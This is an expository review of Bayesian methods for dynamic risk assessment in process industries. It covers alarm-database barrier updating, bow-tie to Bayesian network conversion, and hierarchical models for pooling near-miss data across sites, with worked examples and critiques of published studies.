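A year after the reactor paper, the University of Pennsylvania group studied real incidents in *Operational risk assessment of chemical industries by exploiting accident databases* (Meel, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007). They used reports of releases and spills in the United States collected by the National Response Center. From these they estimated the rate of incidents at individual chemical and petrochemical companies, and the probabilities that different causes, such as operator error, and different types of equipment were involved.

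They checked the forecasts by cross-validation, fitting a model to some of the records and testing it on the rest. Predictions for particular plants and chemicals differed from those for the records as a whole, so an industry average can mislead a plant's owner.

In their 2007 paper, Meel and colleagues also estimated losses. Most spills are small, and a curve fitted to all of them may describe the largest ones badly, so they used extreme value theory to fit a separate distribution to the losses above a threshold. To estimate the total loss in a year, they combined the uncertain number of incidents with the uncertain cost of each, using the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of adding up random quantities. From this they estimated the capital that an industry has at risk.

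The database contains less information about barriers than a plant's own log because it covers events in which something had already escaped and leaves out the upsets that barriers stopped. An analyst can use it to find what share of a company's releases began at a pump, but not how often the company's pumps fail when needed, because no one reports the times they worked.

### Alarms as near-misses

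A plant's control system records those missing successes. Oktem and colleagues divide the range of each process variable into coloured zones, with green for normal operation. When a variable enters yellow, an alarm goes off and operators try to return it to green. If it enters orange, a second alarm goes off and operators must take stronger action. In red, the override controller and then the shutdown system must act. If a temperature climbs through yellow into orange and then returns to green, the operators' first response has failed and their second has worked. The alarm log therefore contains the end states that Meel and Seider's conversion requires.

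A refinery's catalytic cracking unit produced as many as 5,000 to 10,000 alarms a day. In *Incidents Investigation and Dynamic Analysis of Large Alarm Databases in Chemical Plants*, Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2010) tracked the unit's abnormal events and measured how long variables took to recover. Slow recoveries helped identify the variables that gave operators trouble, and the team used the results to suggest changes to the alarms.

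Over several months, such a unit can produce about a million paths through its event trees. Pariyani, Seider and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic risk analysis using alarm databases to improve process safety*, condensed these into a single record, which made the calculations fast enough to run as the data arrived. The record keeps everything the basic update needs, because the likelihood depends only on how many events took each path, not on their order.

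In the second part of that study, Pariyani and colleagues used copulas to link the cracking unit's barriers. With a copula, the posterior no longer splits into separate beta distributions, so they sampled it with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. They found the copulas most useful for the override controller and the shutdown systems, which had little data of their own, because data from the more active barriers could inform their estimates. They also added records of product quality, since an upset that spoils the product may also be a sign of trouble.

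The copula seems to have made little difference for the barriers with plenty of data. Multiplying Oktem and colleagues' average failure probabilities for the two operator responses and the override controller gives 0.00107 per abnormal event. Their estimates for a shutdown and an accident, which allow for dependence, add up to 0.00108. When many events have tested each barrier, little uncertainty remains about the failure probabilities, so correlation between them has little effect.

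The copula and the prior matter more for the shutdown system, which the unit needed only about once every six periods. The article describes weekly updates. If the 13 periods were weeks, the plant would take about 12 years to record 100 demands on the system.

On the same assumption, the estimate of one accident in 31 periods means an accident about every seven months, an implausibly high rate for a working refinery. The data can't rule it out, because even at that rate the unit would have had a 66 percent chance of going 13 periods without an accident.

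Oktem and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the unit's protection met safety integrity level 2, an industry grade for shutdown systems that fail in one in 100 to one in 1,000 demands. They based this on the probability that an abnormal event leads to a shutdown, about one in 1,150. But that probability mainly reflects how well the earlier barriers work. The shutdown system's own implied failure rate, about one in five, would be far too high for level 2.

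Two of the four writers, Oktem and Pariyani, had founded a company that developed software for this kind of analysis, and the article describes the approach as in its infancy. Other groups have since tried similar methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk assessment of chemical process considering dynamic probability of near misses*, tracked flow, level, pressure and temperature in a process that makes styrene, a raw material for plastics. They updated the probability that each variable would become abnormal and the failure rates of the related safety systems, then put both into an event tree. The estimates changed over time as intended, but this does not show that the accident probabilities are accurate.

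### Building a prior by simulation

For barriers with almost no demands, the main way to improve the estimate is to use a better prior. Meel and Seider had based their priors on expert knowledge. Moskowitz instead built priors from a computer model of the plant in *Predicting Alarm And Safety System Performance Using Simulation* (2016), a doctoral thesis that Seider supervised.

The main test case was a steam-methane reformer, a furnace in which steam and natural gas react inside heated tubes to make hydrogen. The method combines three models. The first describes the frequency and size of disturbances, such as drops in steam pressure, the second calculates how the temperatures respond, and the third estimates how quickly an operator reacts. Many disturbances are simulated, and each run records whether the operator keeps the variable from reaching the next alarm zone. The results form the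 prior, which is then updated with the plant's real alarms.

The operator is the hardest part to model. In *Improved Predictions of Alarm and Safety System Performance* (2016), Moskowitz and Seider proposed models of disturbances and response times and validated them with data from an industrial plant. The thesis also relates an operator's response time to how fast the temperature is changing. It then uses models fitted to failures of the first safety system to simulate failures of the second, which is called on less often. Like a copula, this method uses evidence about one barrier to estimate failures of another, but it does so by explicitly modeling how the plant and its operators behave.

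The quality of the prior depends on the plant model used to produce it. In *A Method of Evaluating Plant Models to Predict Safety-System Failure Probabilities*, Moskowitz, Seider and colleagues compared four models of the reformer with temperatures measured at the plant, in the gas leaving the tubes and in the surrounding furnace. When they simulated how conditions changed over time, the models that matched the measurements better also gave better priors. The connection was weaker when they simulated only steady conditions. This is plausible because operators have to respond before changing conditions trigger the next alarm. The researchers also varied the operators' skill and the number of active alarms, so the method can estimate how too many alarms would affect a barrier's reliability.

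Moskowitz and colleagues report that the resulting posteriors are more reliable than those based on a few alarms over a long period. The simulated priors are narrower than typical expert priors, which makes the posteriors narrower too. But a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong value. Suppose the operator fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated disturbances. Treating these runs as real demands would give a prior of Beta(20, 980), and running the simulation 100 times longer would give a prior with the weight of 100,000 demands without adding any knowledge of the plant. The width of the prior should instead reflect uncertainty about the model and its inputs. Otherwise, real evidence could shift it as little as it shifts the prior for the separator's relief valve.

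Ordinary simulation also wastes most of its runs when failures are very rare. If a barrier fails once in a million disturbances, ten million runs will produce only about ten failures. Moskowitz therefore adapted transition path sampling, a method chemists use to study rare changes in molecules. The computer starts with one simulated sequence that ends in a failure, alters it slightly at random, and calculates how the altered sequence unfolds. It uses the likelihood of each new failure sequence to decide whether to keep it, then repeats the process from there.

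In a simulated exothermic reactor, the failure sequences fell into two clusters. Moskowitz also applied the method to an air separation plant. An engineer can use such sequences to decide where an alarm or a new barrier would help most. The sequences show how a failure would develop, but estimating how often it would happen takes a further calculation.

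## How do the bow-tie and Bayesian-network methods of Khakzad and Khan update?

Meel and Seider's method counts upsets without modelling their causes, which a bow-tie includes. Working with Faisal Khan and Paul Amyotte at Memorial University of Newfoundland, Nima Khakzad developed two ways to update a bow-tie. His doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), describes both. The dynamic bow-tie keeps the diagram and revises its two sides with different kinds of data. The Bayesian-network method turns the diagram into a network, in which evidence about one event can revise the probabilities of events on either side.

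### The dynamic bow-tie

The thesis demonstrates the dynamic bow-tie on the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia, where sugar dust exploded in February 2008. The critical event is a concentration of dust high enough to explode. The left side of the bow-tie lists eight causes, including clogged dust pipes, a blocked conveyor and poor housekeeping. The right side lists three barriers: an alarm for high dust concentration, measures to keep the dust from igniting, and vents to stop a first explosion from setting off a larger one. The event is a near-miss if the alarm works and a major accident if all three barriers fail.

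For two of the causes, a formula links the probability of failure to something the plant can measure. The probability that a dust pipe clogs within t years is

1 − exp(−(t/θ)^1.5), where θ = exp(0.01 + 0.2V + 6.75d)

V is the air speed in the pipe in metres per second, and d is the pipe's diameter in metres. For a pipe 0.1 metres wide with an air speed of 2 metres per second, θ is 2.96 years and the probability of clogging within a year is 17.8 percent. Raising the air speed to 6 metres per second reduces that probability to 5.7 percent.

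The conveyor blocks when sugar arrives faster than the belt can carry it away. If the speed of the arriving sugar follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.5 metres per second, the probability of a blockage is e^(−belt speed/1.5). That is 26 percent at a belt speed of 2 metres per second and 7 percent at 4.

When a measurement changes, the analyst puts the new value into the formula and recalculates the tree. This step doesn't use Bayes' theorem. The constants in the formula stay the same no matter how often the pipe clogs, and Khakzad Rostami fitted them to only a few failure times.

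The barriers do get a Bayesian update, using the gamma prior and Poisson counts described earlier. The alarm's prior is equivalent to 0.88 failures in about 2.5 years, a mean of 0.349 a year. In four years of invented records, seven events got past the alarm, so the mean becomes

(0.88 + 7)/(2.5 + 4) = 1.21 a year

The thesis gives a rate of 1.207 failures per year. This is not a probability of failure per demand, which couldn't exceed one. Khakzad Rostami converts the rate into the probability of at least one failure in a year, which rises from 29 to 70 percent.

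The event tree needs a different number, the share of dusty episodes in which the alarm fails. Suppose dust reaches the alarm level ten times a year and the alarm fails in 12 percent of those episodes. The alarm then fails 1.2 times a year on average, with a 70 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. An analyst who put 70 percent on the branch instead of 12 would count the frequency of dust twice, once in the fault tree and once in the alarm's failure rate, making the estimates for everything beyond the alarm almost six times too high.

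Khakzad Rostami then gave each outcome an illustrative cost, from $5,000 for a near-miss to $10 million for a major accident, and plotted the total risk. Air speed affected the risk much more than belt speed did. When the air moved faster than 6 metres per second, the estimated risk in the fifth year stayed below $30,000 at any belt speed. A plant with real failure data to fit the formulas could use such a chart to choose its operating limits.

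### Turning a bow-tie into a network

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and arrows run to it from the variables that directly affect it, called its parents. Each node has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete set of states is the product of one entry from each table:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

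The conversion from a bow-tie has four steps.

1. Each basic cause becomes a node without parents and keeps its probability. A cause that appears in several places in the fault tree becomes a single node.
2. Each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. For an OR gate, the probability of failure is one if any parent has failed and zero otherwise.
3. Each barrier becomes a node. The analyst draws an arrow to it from the critical event or an earlier barrier only if that event or barrier changes its failure probability.
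4. A last node lists the outcomes of the event tree and adds a "safe" outcome for cases in which the critical event never happened.

In one of the thesis's examples, leaking gasoline can generate static electricity, which makes a spark more likely, so the network has an arrow from the leak to ignition. An ordinary event tree could also handle this case, because it starts from the leak and can use the higher ignition probability. The network is more useful when one cause affects both sides of the bow-tie, because separate trees would treat that cause as two unrelated events.

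### A solvent tank with eight outcomes

The main example of the network method is an accident in Bellwood, Illinois, in June 2006. Flammable vapour overflowed from an open tank where workers were heating a solvent mixture and caught fire, killing one person and injuring two. The temperature control had failed, and a broken fan belt had disabled the ventilation. The journal article *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2013) presents the same case.

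In the model, vapour overflows if the automatic and manual temperature controls and the ventilation all fail. The component figures imply an overflow probability of 0.00168. The consequences then depend on whether the vapour ignites and whether the sprinkler and alarm work.

| Ignition | Sprinkler | Alarm | Outcome | Prior probability (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | works | works | Safe evacuation | 0 |
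| no | works | fails | Wet vapour cloud near the ground | 0 |
| no | fails | works | Evacuation, fire possible later | 1,040 |
| no | fails | fails | Vapour cloud, fire possible later | 303 |
| yes | works | works | Fire, moderate damage, few deaths | 323 |
| yes | works | fails | Fire, moderate damage, many deaths | 0.4 |
| yes | fails | works | Fire, high damage, few deaths | 13.5 |
| yes | fails | fails | Fire, high damage, many deaths | 0.0175 |

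The first two outcomes have a probability of zero because the sprinkler starts only in a fire. The alarm fails 0.13 percent of the time in a fire but 22.5 percent when there is only vapour. The worst outcome has a probability of one in 57 million. Before any new evidence, the network gives the same results as the bow-tie, so the conversion itself adds no information.

### Updating and adapting

Khakzad Rostami distinguishes two uses of evidence. "Probability updating" means entering one observed outcome and calculating what probably led to it. For a fire with moderate damage and few deaths, the most probable explanation, at 24 percent, is that the pneumatic control unit, the operator's thermometer and the fan belt all failed.

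The ventilation fails with a probability of 7.45 percent, and the belt breaks with a probability of 5 percent. Given that the ventilation failed, the probability that the belt was broken is 0.05/0.0745, or 67 percent. This is a diagnosis of one accident, so when the analyst clears the evidence and looks at the next batch of solvent, the belt's failure probability is 5 percent again.

"Probability adapting" changes the stored 5 percent itself, using the cases the plant has accumulated. Most writers would call both of these updating, so the terms can be confusing. The beta and gamma calculations in earlier sections correspond to adapting.

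### Learning when the cause is uncertain

If investigators know which components failed in every case, adapting means adding counts as in the beta update, separately for each row of a table. But after an overflow, they may not know whether the belt or the fan failed. The exact posterior is then a weighted mixture of the distributions that would follow from each possibility. More unclear cases complicate the mixture until it becomes impractical to calculate.

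Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990), in *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures*, showed how to update such tables locally, either exactly or approximately. Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen (1992), in *aHUGIN*, built the approximation into an extension of HUGIN, the network software that Khakzad Rostami later used. After each case, the program replaces the mixture with a single distribution that has the same mean. For a component without parents, the new mean is

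(s × m + q)/(s + 1)

where m is the prior mean, s is the prior weight, and q is the probability that the component failed in this case, given everything observed. Suppose a component has a failure probability of 0.20 with the weight of 10 cases, and the evidence from a new case makes its failure 80 percent likely. The new estimate is

(10 × 0.20 + 0.80)/11 = 0.255

If the states of the component's parents are uncertain, the case counts towards each row of the component's table in proportion to the probability that the row applies.

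The program also sets a new prior weight so that the single distribution has the same variance as the mixture. For a component that either works or fails, the weight is m(1 − m)/v − 1, where m is now the new mean and v is the mixture's variance. In the example, the mixture is 80 percent Beta(3, 8) and 20 percent Beta(2, 9), with a variance of 0.01702, so the new weight is 10.15, compared with 11 after a definite failure.

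A cruder method, fractional updating, would add 0.8 failures and 0.2 successes to the counts. It gives the same mean but a weight of 11, as if someone had inspected the component. If the evidence were irrelevant to the component, fractional updating would still add a full case, while the rule would correctly leave the weight at 10.

Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, tested learning on real medical records, in a case where both the node and its parent were known. Their network diagnosed newborn babies with suspected heart disease, and the records covered 168 babies referred to a London hospital. The expert's figures implied that about six of the 31 babies who had been short of oxygen at birth would have a condition called persistent fetal circulation, but 19 had it. The team gave each prediction a penalty, which was larger the lower the probability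 it had given to the actual diagnosis. The standardised penalty kept growing when the expert's figures were held fixed, but with learning it eventually settled around zero, the level expected of a sound model.

Learning works less well for things nobody observes. Olesen and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients in a network for chest disease. With complete data, the estimates came close to the true values after a few hundred cases. When the data covered smoking and breathlessness but not bronchitis, the network overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimated how often bronchitis caused breathlessness. The two errors cancelled out, so the network still estimated the link between smoking and breathlessness correctly. Plant staff who log overflows but don't inspect the failed parts could likewise get the overflow rate right and blame the wrong component.

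The program can also gradually discount old cases, which helps if equipment is ageing. If each new case multiplies the existing weight by 0.99, the total weight can't exceed 100 cases. But in the simulations, discounting this quickly made the estimates fluctuate, and when the data didn't record who had bronchitis, the network's estimates implied that everyone with bronchitis was breathless.

### Four invented years at the solvent tank

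Khakzad Rostami used four years of hypothetical accident data to demonstrate adapting. In the first two years, there were four evacuations without a fire and one fire with moderate damage and few deaths. In the fourth year, there was another evacuation and a fire in which the sprinkler worked but the alarm failed. The worst outcome never occurred, but its estimated probability rose about 10,000-fold, from one in 57 million to about one in 6,000.

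The thesis concludes that this outcome can be expected in the near future unless safety improves. Even the raised estimate is far too low to support that, and much of the increase comes from how the cases were selected. Every case entered into the network began with an overflow. The cases included both successes and failures of the barriers, but none in which the vapour stayed in the tank, so the probability of an overflow could only rise.

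A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. It treats the overflow as a single event with a prior of 0.00168 and a weight of 10 cases, the default that Olesen and colleagues chose for a variable with two states. Each case is one batch of solvent, and the calculation assumes that the tank overflows five times in 3,000 batches, as expected from the prior.

| Cases entered | Calculation | Estimated probability of overflow |
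|---|---|---|
| The five overflows only | (0.0168 + 5)/(10 + 5) | 33% |
| All 3,000 batches | (0.0168 + 5)/(10 + 3,000) | 0.17% |

A plant that performed exactly as expected would then appear 200 times as likely to have an overflow. The analyst can avoid this by entering the other 2,995 batches under the network's "safe" outcome. But a safe batch is weak evidence about the fan belt, because a broken belt does no harm while the temperature stays under control. Inspection records would be stronger evidence of the belt's condition.

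A higher overflow probability can explain only part of the increase in the worst outcome's probability. The overflow probability started at 0.00168 and can't exceed one, so it could raise the worst outcome's probability by a factor of 600 at most, while the reported factor is about 10,000. Most of the rest probably comes from the fire in the fourth year. The prior probability that the alarm would fail in a fire was 0.13 percent. With a prior weight of 10, one failure in two fires would raise it to (0.013 + 1)/12, or 8.4 percent, which is 65 times as high. This is legitimate learning from a precursor, but the size of the update depends on the prior weight. With a weight of 1,000, the estimate would rise only to 0.23 percent.

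In *An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers*, Lee, Khakzad and colleagues (2022) later used real maintenance records to update the failure rate of a pressure relief valve at an ammonia plant. The records, from 2007 to 2016, showed that the valve was inspected and pressure-tested every four years and never failed to open. The team entered zero failures for each four-year period. The valve's estimated mean failure rate fell from 4.35 to 2.97 per million hours, or from one failure in 26 years to one in 38. Almost all of the fall came from this valve's own record, and the rest from the records of three similar valves.

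### Shared causes in an oil well

The thesis's drilling example shows what a network can add to a bow-tie before any new data arrive. Drillers fill a well with heavy mud whose pressure keeps oil and gas out. If the pressure drops too low, fluid enters the well, which is called a kick. A kick becomes a blowout if the crew doesn't detect it, the blowout preventer fails to seal the well, or the casing that lines the well gives way.

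The bow-tie puts the probability of a kick at 0.0122, of missing it at 0.0000086, and of casing failure at 0.0002. The probability of a blowout is therefore about

0.0122 × (0.0000086 + 0.0002) = 2.55 in a million

The model gives each of the blowout preventer's four sealing devices a failure probability of about one in 10,000 and treats them as independent. The chance that all four fail is then almost zero, so the preventer contributes almost nothing to the model's result. Yet the preventer failed to seal the well in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which the thesis recounts.

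Khakzad Rostami used the network to add two shared causes. The same density meter is used in mixing the mud and in detecting a kick, so a faulty meter can cause a kick and help hide it. Poor cementing can weaken the casing and let mud escape into the rock, which lowers the pressure. With these links, the probability of a blowout rises to 4.60 in a million.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the cement. The thesis assumes that poor cementing raises the probability of losing mud from 1 to 10 percent. This raises the probability of a kick from 1.2 to about 2.2 percent in the same wells where the casing can't contain one. The density meter matters little, because undetected kicks account for only about 2.5 percent of blowouts in the network. The 80 percent increase therefore depends mostly on one assumed number, although a real well could have such a link between cementing and mud loss, and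 the bow-tie would miss it.

The thesis then assumes five weeks of precursors, including failures of the pump, its controls and the power supply. Adapting to these data raises the estimated probability of a kick to more than four times its starting value, and that of a blowout to more than seven times. These precursors are all possible causes of a kick and provide no evidence about the casing or the preventer, so it is unclear why the blowout estimate rose so much more. The size of both increases also depends on how much trouble-free drilling the analyst enters alongside the failures. A single well produces few real precursors, which is one reason later work pooled data from many rigs.

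### Networks with a time dimension

The networks described so far do not represent time. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the same set of nodes at successive times, with arrows from a component's condition at one time to its condition at the next. It can therefore represent wear, repair and the order in which components fail.

Khakzad Rostami gives an example with three pumps, one of which is a standby that can fail only after the pump it replaces. A static fault tree ignores this order and gives a probability of 9.8 in 100,000 that all three fail within 100 hours. Accounting for the order halves the probability to 4.9 in 100,000. The thesis uses a related kind of network that divides the operating period into intervals and treats each as a possible failure time. Shorter intervals represent time more precisely but can make the probability tables too large to handle.

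Chati, Zerrouki and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Furnace System Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, applied a dynamic Bayesian network to a furnace in a gas treatment unit at Hassi R'mel in Algeria. They began with a bow-tie covering several operating states of the equipment, then transferred its causes, barriers and outcomes to the network. As precursor data come in, the model revises the failure probabilities of both causes and barriers. In the team's view, the case study validates the model's ability to estimate risk in real time. Comparing those estimates with the furnace's later failures would be a harder test.

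## How can accident rates be estimated from other sites' near-misses?

A single well or reactor may have only a few precursors in a decade, while the rest of its industry has hundreds. To use the industry's data, an analyst has to decide how similar the sites are.

Suppose the average site in an industry loses outside power once every ten years. Over the last ten years, site A had no losses and site B had four. An analyst who used only each site's own record would estimate a rate of zero for A, which isn't credible, and 0.40 a year for B, which may reflect bad luck. An analyst who treated all sites as identical would estimate 0.10 a year for both. But at that rate a site would have four or more losses in ten years only about 2 percent of the time, so B is probably worse than average.

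A hierarchical model is a compromise in which each site has its own rate, but all the rates come from a common distribution. If that distribution is Gamma(2, 20), the average rate is 0.10 a year and 90 percent of sites have rates between about 0.02 and 0.24. The common distribution is each site's prior, and the update for events per year works as before.

| Assumption | Site A, no events in 10 years | Site B, four events in 10 years |
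|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0 | 0.40 |
| All sites identical | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hierarchical | (2 + 0)/(20 + 10) = 0.067 | (2 + 4)/(20 + 10) = 0.20 |

With a common Gamma(α, β), the estimate for a site with x events in T years is a weighted average of its own rate and the industry's:

(α + x)/(β + T) = w × x/T + (1 − w) × α/β, where w = T/(β + T)

Here each site's own record gets a weight of one third. After 40 years at the same raw rates, that weight would be two thirds, and the estimates would be 0.033 and 0.30. β is the prior weight of the rest of the industry, measured in years, and it is large when the sites are very similar.

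### Learning the common distribution

The example took Gamma(2, 20) as given. In practice the analyst has to learn it from the sites' records, so the full model has three levels:

xᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢTᵢ)

λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β)

(α, β) ~ g

The symbol ~ means "comes from the distribution", and the subscript i labels the site. In the last line, g is a hyperprior, which is a prior on the parameters of the common distribution.

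For any pair of values α and β, the probability of x events at a site in T years is the negative binomial used earlier for forecasts, with α and β in place of A and B. Multiplying these probabilities across all sites gives the pair's likelihood, and multiplying that likelihood by g and rescaling gives the pair's posterior weight. To estimate one site's rate, the analyst updates Gamma(α, β) with that site's record for every pair, then averages the results using these weights. For a new site with no record, the analyst averages the Gamma(α, β) curves with the same weights.

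*Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) describes a popular shortcut called empirical Bayes, in which the analyst uses only the pair with the highest likelihood. The shortcut ignores uncertainty about that pair, so its intervals tend to be too narrow.

They compared the two methods on 23 nuclear plant records, which contain 29 losses of outside power in about 332 years. Eight records have no losses. The best-fitting distribution was Gamma(2.1, 23), with a mean of 0.09 losses a year and a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.20. The full model gave the same figures because the data left little uncertainty about the distribution's two parameters.

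Using the fitted distribution as a prior can change which site looks worse. One of the 23 records has a single loss in 3.9 years and another has five in 21.5 years. The first has a slightly higher raw rate, 0.25 a year against 0.23. With Gamma(2.1, 23) as the prior, the estimates are 0.12 and 0.16 a year respectively, because five events are better evidence of a problem than one.

In Kelly and Atwood's first simulation of the full model, two chains started from different values still disagreed after more than a million steps. The data determined the mean rate, α/β, much more precisely than α or β separately, so α and β were almost perfectly correlated. When Kelly and Atwood rewrote the model in terms of the mean and the relative spread, the chains converged within a few thousand steps.

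### When there are only a few sites

With few sites, the hyperprior can matter as much as the data. Suppose the analyst knows that the mean rate is 0.10 events a year but not how much sites differ. The sites may be similar (β = 80 years), moderately different (β = 20) or very different (β = 5). Four sites have each run for ten years, and one had four events while the other three had none.

One analyst starts out 80 percent sure that the sites are much alike, and another starts out 80 percent sure that they are very different. Each splits the remaining 20 percent equally between the other two possibilities. The table also gives their estimates for 20 sites with the same pattern, where 15 sites had no events and five had four each.

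| Initial view | Site with four events, 4 sites | Site with none, 4 sites | Site with four events, 20 sites | Site with none, 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably much alike | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.30 | 0.034 |
| Probably very different | 0.29 | 0.036 | 0.30 | 0.033 |

With four sites, the analysts' estimates for a site without events differ almost twofold. With 20, they practically agree.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, found the same problem in data on coaching for a school test. A uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools worked well with eight schools. With only three, it left substantial probability on implausibly large differences, so the analyst would have learned too little about each school from the others. Gelman corrected this with a half-Cauchy prior, a curve that peaks at zero and falls off slowly.

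The inverse-gamma prior, a popular alternative, had the opposite fault. Even with eight schools, it concentrated the posterior near zero and made the schools look too similar, although analysts used it because they thought it carried almost no information. Gelman recommends starting with the uniform prior and using a half-t prior, such as the half-Cauchy, when there are fewer than about five groups. Simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) mostly support this advice. Half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation in most settings, although inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

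More sites help less if their rates differ by orders of magnitude. Kelly and Atwood reanalysed failure rates of digital control equipment, for which many of the sources' intervals didn't overlap. They tried both a gamma and a lognormal as the common distribution, and used two different hyperpriors for the lognormal.

| Common distribution | Mean rate | Median rate | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
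| Gamma | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| Lognormal, narrow hyperprior | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| Lognormal, broad hyperprior | 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.55 |

The medians and 95th percentiles are similar, but the mean varies twelvefold, and in the last row it is higher than the 95th percentile. A lognormal distribution's mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), so even a small probability of a very large σ greatly raises the mean. Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may be more representative in such cases. But event trees normally use means, and the expected number of failures across an industry depends heavily on its few worst sites, which the median does not account for.

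### Sparse data from an offshore platform

In *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, a master's thesis at Memorial University, El-Gheriani (2017) applied hierarchical models to accidents with little data on their causes. The first example is a device with ten data sources, which together recorded 28 failures in 1,458 trials. Because these are failures per demand, the model treats each source's failure count as binomial and uses a common beta distribution for the sources' failure probabilities.

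The plain average of the ten failure rates is 1.8 percent, and the hierarchical mean is 2.1 percent. El-Gheriani calls the hierarchical mean the "precise value" of the failure probability, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.009 to 8.4 percent. The distribution describes the failure rate to expect from an eleventh source, and the wide interval shows that this rate is still very uncertain given data from the other ten.

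El-Gheriani then added a new source with seven failures in 125 trials, a rate of 5.6 percent, and calculated an updated probability of 2.6 percent. The calculation used the posterior means of the two beta parameters as the new prior, and the result implies a prior weight of several hundred trials. The ten sources' rates differ too much to justify that weight. The variation left after subtracting what chance alone would produce supports a prior weight of only about 65 trials, which would put the new source at about 4 percent. The parameter means are probably inflated by simulation draws in which the sources are almost identical. An analyst can avoid the problem by adding the new source to the data and rerunning the whole model.

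The thesis's main case is a bow-tie diagram for a gas leak and fire like the one that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. El-Gheriani assumed ten records, covering a total of 24 years of operation, for four causes of the leak, and compared the hierarchical estimates with a plain average of the ten rates. For main pump failure, the average is 1.73 failures a year and the hierarchical estimate is 1.43.

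Most of that gap arises because the plain average gives a one-year record as much weight as a six-year record. Dividing all 34 pump failures by all 24 years gives 1.42 per year, almost the hierarchical figure, and the same calculation comes close for two of the other three causes. The hierarchical model would therefore have shown less benefit over a fairer baseline such as this one.

The estimated probability of a leak was 7.1 percent with the hierarchical figures and 10.6 percent with the averages. Both calculations seem to multiply by the probability of communication failure twice. If the two entries are for the same failure, counting it once would raise the hierarchical result to 13.4 percent, a bigger change than switching methods makes. The difference between the methods' results doesn't show which is more accurate, though El-Gheriani treats it as evidence that the hierarchical method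 is more effective.

### Accidents and near-accidents as competing outcomes

The models described so far estimate one rate or failure probability at a time. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) combines a hierarchical model with a multinomial likelihood, which treats accidents and near-accidents as competing outcomes of the same initiating events, and applies the combined model to offshore blowouts.

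Suppose a kick in an oil well can end in one of three ways. The crew controls it, some fluid leaks, or the well blows out. If these outcomes have probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, which add up to one, the probability of seeing them x₁, x₂ and x₃ times in n kicks is

n!/(x₁! × x₂! × x₃!) × θ₁^x₁ × θ₂^x₂ × θ₃^x₃

The conjugate prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two outcomes. A Dirichlet(90, 9, 1) prior is equivalent to having seen 90 controlled kicks, nine leaks and one blowout, so the probability that a kick leads to a blowout starts at 1 percent. After 100 more kicks without a blowout, this probability falls to 1/200, or 0.5 percent.

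That result is the same whether all 100 kicks were controlled or 20 of them leaked, because with this prior a leak counts only as a kick that didn't become a blowout. The leaks can raise the estimate only if the analyst links the outcomes in some other way.

One way is to give each barrier's failure probability its own prior. For example, the first barrier might stop a kick from leaking and the second stop a leak from becoming a blowout, each with a Beta(10, 90) prior. The prior probability of a blowout is again 1 percent.

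| Record of 100 kicks | Blowout probability, Dirichlet prior | Blowout probability, separate barrier priors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 controlled | 0.5% | 10/200 × 10/100 = 0.5% |
| 80 controlled, 20 leaks | 0.5% | 30/200 × 10/120 = 1.25% |

In each of the 20 leaks, the first barrier failed and the second worked. The Dirichlet prior gives the second barrier a weight of only ten demands, so its 20 successes lower its estimated failure probability enough to exactly offset the rise in the first barrier's. With a weight of 100 demands, they would offset only part of that rise.

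A hierarchical model can also link leaks to blowouts, because rigs with many leaks may have more blowouts. Suppose half of all rigs are good and half are poor.

| Kind of rig | Controlled | Leak | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Poor | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Before any data from a rig, the probability that one of its kicks becomes a blowout is 1.05 percent. If the rig then has 20 kicks, and four leak but none blow out, the probability that it is a poor rig rises from 50 to 92 percent, and the blowout probability rises to 1.85 percent. If the crew had controlled all 20 kicks, the blowout probability would have fallen to 0.16 percent. The strength of the link between leaks and blowouts has to be estimated from rigs that have had both, and there have been few blowouts.

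Khakzad and colleagues concluded that their model outperformed conventional approaches. An earlier paper, *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, by Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), also favoured a hierarchical model over ordinary Bayesian updating, using the Deepwater Horizon blowout as its case. One disaster can't establish how accurate the method's probabilities are. To check that, analysts would need to test its forecasts on rigs or years they had left out when fitting the model.

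An analyst can also use kicks, leaks and blowout-preventer failures from many rigs to fit a common distribution to each branch of an event tree, and then update it with one rig's record. Halim (2019) similarly fitted a hierarchical model to general offshore data and then added near-misses from a particular facility.

### Are the sites exchangeable?

All of these models assume that the sites are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the counts, the analyst could swap the sites' names without changing any expectation about them. The sites' true rates may still differ widely. The assumption fails if the analyst already knows something that sets one site apart, such as that it is twice as old as the rest or drills in much deeper water.

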